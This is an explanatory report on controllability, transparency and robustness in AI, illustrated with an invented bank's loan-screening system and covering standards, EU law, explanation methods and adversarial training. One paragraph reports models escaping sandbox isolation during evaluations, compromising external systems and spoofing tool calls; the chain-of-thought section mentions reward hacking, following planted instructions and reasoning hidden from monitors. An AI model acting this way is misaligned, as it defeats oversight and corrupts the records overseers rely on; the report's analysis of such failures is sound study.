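# Transparency, robustness and traceability in controllable AI, and the trade-offs between them

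## What it takes to control an AI system, and where the three requirements come from

A controllable AI system is one that people can watch, correct and take over while it is in use. Control matters most where software decides, or helps to decide, who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. Governments and standards bodies usually ask the makers of such systems for three properties. *Transparency* means that a stated audience can get accurate information about a system, its design and its outputs. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because of an attack. *Traceability* means that people can reconstruct from records how a system, or one of its outputs, came about.

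The list took its present shape in 2019, when an expert group of the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies) and a Chinese government committee each issued principles for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in 2024 the European Union turned much of the list into law with its AI Act. Since about 2019, engineers have also worried that the properties conflict, and that a system people can understand may be less capable or easier to attack than one they cannot.

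### What controllability means

The most detailed definition comes from ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024). ISO and IEC are the bodies through which national standards organisations agree on voluntary international standards. The specification uses *control* in the engineering sense of comparing a system's output with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ. A *controller* is an authorised human, or another external agent, who does this. Because the controller must be external, an AI system never controls itself on this definition. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes is therefore no more controllable, though it may be a better model. ISO/IEC treat a controllable system as two systems joined together, one that does the AI work and one that does the controlling.

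ISO/IEC set two conditions for controlling an AI system. The system must represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes.

Take a bank that uses an AI system to screen applications for consumer loans. The system reads each application and then approves it, declines it or passes it to a loan officer, who must be able to stop the system and correct it. (The bank is invented, and so are its numbers below.)

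A *state* here is a stage of operation that someone can recognise and name. The bank might define four: deciding normally, approving automatically while sending every likely refusal to an officer, paused, and running on the previous version of the model. ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for someone to test it, be visible to qualified people through means such as logs, and be reachable through a defined set of operations. A vague impression that the system is behaving oddly would not qualify as a state. Under the same definitions, an uncertain state counts as unsafe, so if the officer cannot tell whether the system has paused, she should treat it as unsafe.

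The officer acts through *control points*, the parts of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a pause switch, an override on a single file, or the score below which the system declines. A system is *out of control* when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for, or execute, feasible instructions. Suppose the officer presses pause and the dashboard turns grey, but the overnight job that prints refusal letters never receives the signal, so the letters still go out. Because a pause button can be easy to find without being connected to anything, ISO/IEC distinguish controllability from *user controllability*, an item in their quality model for AI that concerns the interface.

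*Transfer of control* is a separate step that moves the control points from one controller to another without itself changing what the system does. One controller releases the points and the other takes them over, ideally with a confirmation, because either may be unsure who is in charge during the handover.

Every intervention also has a cost, which ISO/IEC define to include time, energy, material and side effects on the outside world. Suppose the system handles 600 applications a day and the officers can review 60 by hand. Pausing it for one day leaves 540 applications, which would take the officers nine working days to review even if no new ones arrived. An officer who knows this will hesitate before pausing the system. The state in which only likely refusals go to a person requires much less manual review, so a designer who works out the costs beforehand has a good reason to build it.

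The bank can test whether the controls work. TS 8200 has separate parts on verification, which covers functional and non-functional tests of controllability, and on validation, which includes retrospective validation. A functional test might be to press pause in the middle of a batch and count the letters that still go out, while a non-functional test might measure how long the system takes to stop.

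### What each property adds, and what fails without it

The two conditions do not mention robustness or traceability, and the only transparency they require is that the controller can tell which state the system is in. The officer needs robustness, traceability and fuller transparency to use her controls well.

Transparency gives the person overseeing an AI system the information she needs to decide whether to intervene. If the system scores applicants, she needs to know what its developers built it for, which applicants they tested it on, how often it errs, and what drove the score in front of her. Without that information, she can still pause the system, but she has no basis for deciding when to do so.

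What the operator has learned by watching the system holds only while it keeps behaving the same way, so she needs it to be robust. Suppose a payroll company changes its file format and monthly incomes start arriving in the field for yearly ones. A robust system rejects the implausible values or passes those files to a person. A fragile one could use the wrong figures and decline a couple of hundred people by midday. If small disturbances swing the outputs, she also cannot predict what a correction such as lowering a threshold will do. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, NIST calls for systems to perform steadily and, in unexpected settings, to behave in ways that minimise harm to people.

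Traceability lets her correct past decisions. Once she has stopped the system, she has to find the applicants it wrongly declined, which requires records linking each letter to the input, model version and threshold behind it. Without these records she can correct only future decisions, and she may repair the wrong part because she cannot tell whether the fault lay in the payroll file, the model or a colleague's override. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a guide to the European principles, likewise justifies documenting data, processes and decisions on the grounds that people can then find out why a decision was wrong and prevent further errors.

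How much each property matters depends on how closely a person oversees the system. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 183 publications, describes a scale of human involvement. A human *in the loop* can intervene in individual decisions, as a physician does when reviewing a suggested diagnosis. A human *on the loop* mostly monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong, like the remote operator of a self-driving car. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes. A loan officer who signs off every file relies on transparency, because she needs the system's reasons while she is deciding on each applicant. If she instead watches a dashboard while the system works through 600 files, she relies more on robustness, because a lot can go wrong between checks. If nobody is watching, the bank relies on traceability, because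 it has little besides its records to learn from.

Transparency, robustness and traceability together are not enough for control. If the bank's system had full documentation, steady behaviour and complete logs but no control points, the bank's officers could understand, predict and audit it but could not stop it.

Real failures tend to be messier than the bank's. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in internal cybersecurity evaluations got around their isolation from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, relays the findings of an independent review of the incident. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages they should not have shared, and roughly 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated showed spoofed tool calls (a tool call is an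 agent's request to run a program or fetch data). The breach was a failure of control, and the spoofing was also a problem for traceability, because an investigator cannot trust every entry in such a transcript to be a true account of what the agent did.

### How the main texts group the three

Not all the texts that made transparency, robustness and traceability standard requirements give them separate functions, as this report has so far. The texts differ most on traceability.

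| Text | Transparency | Robustness | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | A requirement of its own | A separate requirement, together with safety | A part of transparency |
| OECD principles | A principle of its own, with explainability | A principle of its own, with security and safety | Serves accountability |
| China's governance principles, 2019 | Under a heading on safety and controllability | Under the same heading, as reliability | Under the same heading |
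| NIST, 2023 | Paired with accountability | Under "valid and reliable" | Data provenance falls under "accountable and transparent" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Article 13 | Article 15, with accuracy and cybersecurity | Article 12, as automatic logging |

The European expert group divided transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. This grouping makes some sense because, as PANELFIT noted, traceability makes both auditing and explanation easier. But it hides a difference in audience. The bank may keep excellent logs that only its own auditors read, which would make its system traceable but not transparent to applicants. It could also publish a clear description of the system but keep no record of individual decisions. A team that reports on "transparency" as one item can therefore cover part of it well and leave out the rest.

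In the OECD's principles, by contrast, traceability serves accountability, so logs are kept because somebody will have to answer for what is in them. NIST's approach is similar. It puts transparency and accountability in one category, because accountability presupposes transparency, and draws that category as a column that touches all the others. In NIST's scheme, transparency lets people find out what happened in the system, which is much of what traceability means elsewhere.

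NIST also split robustness between two categories. Steady performance under varied circumstances belongs to "valid and reliable", while adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, are among the concerns of "secure and resilient". Anyone who compares claims about robustness therefore has to check whether they cover deliberate attacks or only varied circumstances. (NIST are revising the framework, so the grouping may change.) Kowald and colleagues treat transparency, robustness and accountability as three of six separate requirements. They trace transparency to the moral principle that decisions should be explicable, and the other two to the prevention of harm.

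Of the five sets of principles, only China's has controllability in the heading. Under China's principles, AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and gradually auditable and traceable, as part of a single effort to keep AI safe and under control.

The AI Act gives each property its own article and covers human oversight alongside them in Article 14, the Act's closest counterpart to TS 8200. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and can monitor, override and interrupt them where appropriate. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight. The Act's division is the most practical of the five for the bank, because a system can keep good logs and still fail on robustness, and separate duties make that failure visible.

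In *Controllable AI*, Peter Kieseberg and co-authors (2023) doubt that the full list is achievable. They argue that deep learning models are hard to explain, and that demanding complete trustworthiness may rule out complex systems that are useful in practice. They propose focusing instead on control, which means detecting when control is being lost and regaining it. ISO/IEC similarly write that controllability can be important where the underlying techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

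The argument holds for the officer, who does not need to follow the model's arithmetic to send its refusals to a colleague. But she needs information about what the system is doing to detect a loss of control, and records to undo the damage. So control can replace a complete understanding of the model, but hardly transparency or traceability. Control also serves whoever holds it. A bank with perfect control over its screening system could use the system to discriminate against applicants.

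### Who owes what under EU law, and from when

The AI Act divides its duties between two roles. A *provider* develops a system and places it on the market. The Act defines a *deployer* as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). If the bank buys its screening system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own system can be both. The detailed duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, as *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, confirms. Roughly, the firm has to build the controls and the bank has to appoint a competent person with the authority to use them.

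None of that binds either of them yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. According to the regulation's recitals, technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which together would have made compliance much more expensive.

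Two papers disagree about which sections of the Act's Chapter III were postponed. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, lists Sections 1 to 3, whereas Kainan and Hershman list only Sections 2 and 3. The text in the Official Journal supports Mahale's account, as it postpones all three sections except Article 6(5). The difference matters because Section 1 contains Article 6, the rule for classifying a system as high-risk.

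The classification matters to a declined applicant because Article 86 entitles people to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system has contributed to a decision that seriously affects them. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the Commission's online edition of the amended text, places this right in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. Mahale concludes that the right has applied since then, while the logging and documentation duties that could provide evidence for an explanation start sixteen months later.

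That is correct on the face of the text, but there may not yet be any systems to which the right applies. A Council of the EU working document from the proposal stage addressed this question and pointed out that Article 6 does not apply until Section 1 does. If so, no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not Article 6 applies yet.

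The rule on older systems makes her case harder. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that came onto the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts every credit-scoring system now in use from both Article 86 and the duty to keep logs. The European Union explains in a recital that once a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a system before the deadline, it may go on selling the same type and model with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore buy an existing screening system in 2029 and run it without the logs or oversight features that the Act requires of new ones, and its supplier would have a reason to put off any redesign.

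## What transparency means and how it is measured

A declined applicant, a loan officer and an outside researcher can all ask the bank for more transparency but want different things. "Transparency" can refer to documents about a system, a model simple enough to follow, an explanation of a single output, or access to the model itself. Kowald and colleagues define transparency and explainability together, as how understandable a system is and what information people get to explain its decisions. That definition is adequate for a survey, but a bank needs to distinguish the four meanings to decide what to give each person.

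### Four things called transparency

*Documentation* is a written account of what the developers built the system for, what data they used, how they tested it and where it fails. The software firm gives it to the bank and may publish part of it. The officer can use it to judge whether the system suits the bank's applicants. If the firm tested the system only on salaried employees, she should not let it score freelancers unsupervised. She cannot learn from the documentation why the system declined a particular person.

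An *interpretable model* is one whose computation a person can follow from input to output. The usual example in lending is a scorecard, which might add 30 points for five years in the same job, subtract 40 for a missed payment and decline anyone below 200. Anyone with the card can work out an applicant's score by hand, spot a rule that makes no sense and remove it. Models become less interpretable as they grow, because nobody can keep track of a decision tree with 4,000 branches, even if each branch is readable. Interpretable models may also predict less well than other models, though researchers dispute how often.

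When the model is too complex to follow, the bank can run a separate program that probes it after the fact and produces a *post-hoc explanation*, such as a list of the features that mattered most to one score. The officer or the applicant gets a few lines about one decision, and can check whether a listed feature is wrong and contest the outcome. But the explanation is the second program's account of the model, and it may be mistaken.

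*Access* means that outsiders get the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which determine its outputs) or some other way to examine its internals. A researcher with access can submit 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decision changes, without relying on the firm's claims. The weights are useless to an applicant, who would see only a file of several billion numbers. Access can also make a system easier to attack, which is one reason firms give for refusing it.

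### How a Shapley explanation works

SHAP is probably the best-known method of post-hoc explanation for systems like the bank's. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, building on a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among cooperating players. SHAP treats the features of an application as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

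Write v(S) for the score the model gives when it knows only the features in a set S. If there are n features in total and s of them are in S, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features already known. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes.

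Suppose the system scores an applicant at 0.2 given no information about him, 0.5 given only his income (feature A), 0.3 given only how long he has held his job (feature B), and 0.9 given both.

| Order | Change from A (income) | Change from B (time in job) |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

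Income gets 0.45 and time in the job gets 0.25. Together they add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9. The values always sum to this difference, so the explanation accounts for the whole score.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software typically fills the gaps with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. The starting point of 0.2 is the average score of some comparison group, and the explanation can change if the bank picks a different group. The number of sets doubles with every added feature. Twenty features give 1,048,576 sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of the sets or uses shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

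The calculation uses only the model's output scores, so it cannot show how the model arrived at them. In the example, income adds 0.3 by itself, time in the job adds 0.1 by itself, and the two together add another 0.3 on top of that. The method splits this last 0.3 equally, which gives Shapley values of 0.45 for income and 0.25 for time in the job. A second system that adds 0.45 for this income and 0.25 for this time in the job, with no interaction between them, would receive the same values, so an officer who sees only those values could not tell which system she has. But if the applicant's income were missing from his file, his score would fall by 0.6 in the first system and by 0.45 in the second.

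The values compare the applicant's income with the incomes in the comparison group, so he also cannot use them to work out how his score would change if he earned more.

### A model's written reasoning

Reasoning models seem to make transparency easier. Developers train these language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, so if the bank used one to read applications, the officer could read those steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, explains how far she could rely on them.

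The notes differ from a post-hoc explanation because the model writes them before its answer and uses them to produce it. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, which passes information in one direction through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's memory.

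The notes still do not make the model interpretable. A scorecard contains the whole calculation, whereas much of a reasoning model's computation happens between words and leaves no text. The model might write about an applicant's income and time in the job but not mention the postcode, even though the postcode changed its answer. On easy tasks the model does not need to write anything down, so harmless-looking notes are weak evidence that it did no other reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning could be only the harmless part. Models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned from human text, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

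In practice the notes have been useful. Models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, or followed malicious instructions planted in a web page, often wrote in the notes that they were doing so. If developers reward notes that look good, the notes may reflect the real decision less faithfully. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show the notes to users, because public scrutiny could push developers into that kind of training. Researchers can partly check the notes by altering them and seeing whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the answer depended little on the notes.

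### Fidelity, simulatability and stability

Researchers commonly judge explanations by three measures, but an explanation can score well on all three and still mislead people. Suppose the bank's explanation program summarizes the screening system in one rule, "the system declines anyone who earns less than €24,000 a year", and the rule matches the system's decision on 570 of the day's 600 applications.

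*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation agrees with what the model does. The rule agrees in 95% of cases, but this average does not show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. The 30 mismatches could all be self-employed people, whom the model judges mainly on how much their income varies. Agreement on outputs also does not prove that the model uses income, since it could be using postcodes where incomes are low. For a list of important features, testers can instead blank out the top features and check whether the score moves as much as the list implies.

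*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output from the explanation or, for an interpretable model, from the model itself. The bank could give its officers 50 new files and ask them what the system will decide, once with the explanation and once without. It needs both results, because if the system approves 80% of applicants, an officer who always guesses "approve" will be right 80% of the time. Simulatability doesn't measure whether people predict correctly for the right reason. The officers would do well with the income rule even if the system were using postcodes. The result also depends on who takes the test, so a good score among loan officers is little evidence of how well applicants would do.

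*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the same case again. If the explanation for an identical file cites income on Monday and postcode on Tuesday, the applicant can't tell which reason to contest. A stable explanation can still be false, like the income rule, which never changes for anyone. An explanation can also be too stable, since a model that treats two similar applicants differently should get two different explanations.

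The scorecard is its own explanation, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. For any other system, the bank would learn more by measuring fidelity separately for groups such as the self-employed than by raising average fidelity from 95% to 97%.

### How much companies disclose

Documentation needs a different kind of measure. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities publish an annual index for developers of *foundation models*, the large models on which other companies build products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scores 13 companies by the number of indicators, out of 100, on which they disclose enough. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.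 For example, one indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed training data, and another covers whether the developer has released the weights.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Of the 13 companies it scored, seven submitted reports. The team collected the information itself for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and people reviewed what the agents found.

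| Edition | Average score | Top score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Public information on 10 companies |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | Reports from 14 companies, same indicators |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 13 companies, new indicators, reports from seven |

IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell sharply, but the editions are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the team changed the indicators for the first time and made several stricter. The team also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

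Still, some of the decline is probably real. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven lost points. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, and stricter questions are unlikely to explain all of that. The other four lost fewer than ten points each, while IBM and Writer gained. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The 2024 rise needs similar caution, because companies could publish new information through the Index's own reports for the first time that year. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

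Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six of them, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This omission weakens the rest of the documentation, because a model trained on the test questions will look better than it is.

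The results also show that a company can release a model's weights and still document little about it. The five companies with open weights outscored the others on average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A researcher can download one of Alibaba's open models and run any test on it, but she can't find out what Alibaba trained it on. A bank choosing a model may get more information from a supplier that sells mainly to businesses, since the four such companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models.

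None of the 100 indicators measures whether a person can follow how the model computes its output, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its model is interpretable. One indicator gives credit for showing users the model's intermediate text, a practice on which Korbak and colleagues declined to make a recommendation.

### What the law requires people to explain

Article 13 of the AI Act covers the provider's obligations to the deployer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the software firm must design a high-risk system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and robustness, the circumstances that could reduce them, known risks, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs. The officer would especially want two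 other items, but the firm must report performance on particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable".

Article 13 therefore does not demand an interpretable model. A firm could comply with a model that nobody can follow, as long as the bank learns enough to make sense of the scores. The applicant receives nothing under this article, which is in any case among the postponed duties. (Article 50, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain, is a separate set of transparency duties, most of which began in August 2026.)

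Article 86, the one that concerns applicants, obliges the bank to give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions made on the basis of a system's output (AI Act Service Desk), so the bank cannot avoid the duty by having an officer sign the refusal. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for the article, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a purpose the article does not state. Applicants may not be able to use Article 86 for some time, because it is doubtful whether any system yet counts as high-risk. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does for some decisions.

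Under the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. It was unclear what this meant in practice until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. It refused to say more, claiming the rest was a trade secret.

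An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

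Shapley values do not answer that question, as the example of the two systems showed. A bank that sends applicants a ranked list of features may meet the duty in some other way, but it would be safer to run a changed application through the real model and add the result, in a sentence such as "with an income of €27,000 we would have approved this loan". The words "actually applied" also matter for fidelity. The bank could hardly defend the €24,000 rule to a self-employed applicant whose refusal had nothing to do with it, even if the rule performs well on average.

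The Court held that a company cannot withhold everything by calling it a trade secret, and that an Austrian rule generally denying access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. But the applicant has no automatic right to see the secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she gets. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert had in mind.

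The GDPR right is available today, which makes it more useful to the bank's applicants than Article 86. Its main limit is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. However, in an earlier case, SCHUFA (2023), the Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The GDPR would therefore probably still apply if an officer nearly always follows a score that the bank buys from an agency. Article 86 should matter most where a person really made the decision and the score was one consideration among several.

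## What robustness means and what it costs in accuracy

A system can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail under another, though laws and standards often treat robustness as one property. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers and concluded that researchers define the term poorly. Their review separates natural disturbances from deliberate attacks. The bank should also separate two kinds of natural disturbance, noise and changed conditions, because they need different tests.

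### Noise, changed conditions and attackers

*Noise* is random error in the inputs, such as a blurred scan of a payslip or a mistyped digit. The bank can test robustness to noise by adding typical errors to 1,000 old files and counting how many decisions change.

*Changed conditions*, which researchers call distribution shift, are systematic differences between the data a model learned from and the data it now gets. If interest rates double, people on the same income can no longer afford the same loan. The model's rules are then out of date, even though every file may be accurate. The bank can test for this by training a model on applications up to 2023 and scoring it on those from 2025. Retraining often helps, but Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, warn that a retrained system can behave in unintended ways if nobody tests it thoroughly.

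An *attacker* looks for the input that does the most damage. For example, an applicant who knows that the system counts regular transfers as salary could ask a friend to send him the same amount every month. A test with random errors would miss this, because they would almost never produce that pattern. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internals, while in a black-box attack he can only submit inputs and watch the results.

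A model can withstand one kind of disturbance and fail under another. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with three trained to resist attacks. On images with heavy artificial fog, the ordinary classifier was right 74% of the time and the other three between 22% and 39%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since training against attacks helps on average across the types of image corruption tested.

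### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters that make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss is a number for how wrong an output is. To prepare a model for an attacker, developers instead minimise the average of the *worst* loss that the attacker could cause:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over all inputs. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set Δ of permitted changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) applied this objective, which has a long history in robust optimisation, to neural networks.

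What counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of changes the attacker may make. Image researchers usually let the attacker change every colour value by a small amount, typically up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right set depends on the application. A loan applicant can reword his job description or time his transfers, but he can't easily change the repayment history that a credit agency holds. If the bank leaves a feasible change out of Δ, training will not prepare the system for it.

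Nobody can solve the objective exactly for a large network, so developers use *adversarial training* as an approximation:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, find the small change that raises the loss fastest, apply it, and repeat several times without leaving Δ.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered examples.
4. Continue with the next batch.

If step 2 uses ten small changes, each parameter update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The search can also miss the worst change, leaving the model exposed to an attacker who searches better.

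*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter them, but testers can only measure it against the attacks they try. Many published defences looked strong at first but failed against better attacks. RobustBench therefore runs the same suite of four attacks, AutoAttack, on every model. The *RobustBench* paper cites an earlier large study in which AutoAttack gave a more reliable figure than the original publication for almost every defence.

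### A guarantee from random noise

Some methods prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the output. One of these, *randomised smoothing*, works for networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it.

The method makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the winning one on a share p of the noisy copies. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

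R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. If the model gave the same answer on 99% of the copies, the radius would be 1.16, and at 60% it would be only 0.13.

The proof uses the worst model that fits what the tester knows. When the attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The model that loses the most votes has a straight boundary between its two answers, at right angles to the move. Its winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other model with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the model works.

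The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image, a distance of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. In practice, software estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. It also covers only whether the answer stays the same, so it can hold for a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *Certified accuracy* below is the share of images for which the smoothed model's answer was correct and guaranteed at the given radius. *Clean accuracy* is the share the same model got right when nobody had tampered with the images.

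| Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger guarantees need more noise, which also hides details that the model needs, so clean accuracy falls.

### The argument that the conflict is inherent

NIST acknowledges that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust, however much data it learns from.

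The task is abstract, but it also applies to the bank. Suppose the system must sort applicants into good and bad risks. It has one strong feature, say the repayment record, that indicates the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, such as details of each person's spending. Each weak feature averages +0.03 for good risks and −0.03 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is right only about 51% of the time.

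Together the weak features are highly predictive. If they vary independently, the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way will rely heavily on this average.

If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06, the weak features of a bad risk average +0.03, as those of a good risk normally do, and predictions based on them are right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature, the repayment record, is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't reverse it. A classifier that uses only the repayment record is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but without one it is almost five points less accurate than a classifier that relies on the weak features.

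A compromise between the two classifiers has the same problem. A good applicant with a misleadingly bad record and healthy spending looks the same on paper as a bad applicant with a bad record who has disguised his spending. If every applicant could disguise his spending, there would be 19 disguised cases for each honest exception, because the record is right 95% of the time. A classifier that is right about the exception must therefore misclassify the 19 disguised cases. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

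### Two replies

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image data doesn't meet the proof's condition that an attacker can make cases from different classes identical. They measured the distance between classes in four image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one colour value. An attacker is usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031, which is too little to make the two images identical even if both are altered. The other collections gave similar results, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

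Yang and colleagues then proved that whenever classes are this far apart, there is a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Nobody can build it directly, because that would require knowing every possible member of each class. The data therefore allows both kinds of accuracy, but the proof gives no method for training a model that has both.

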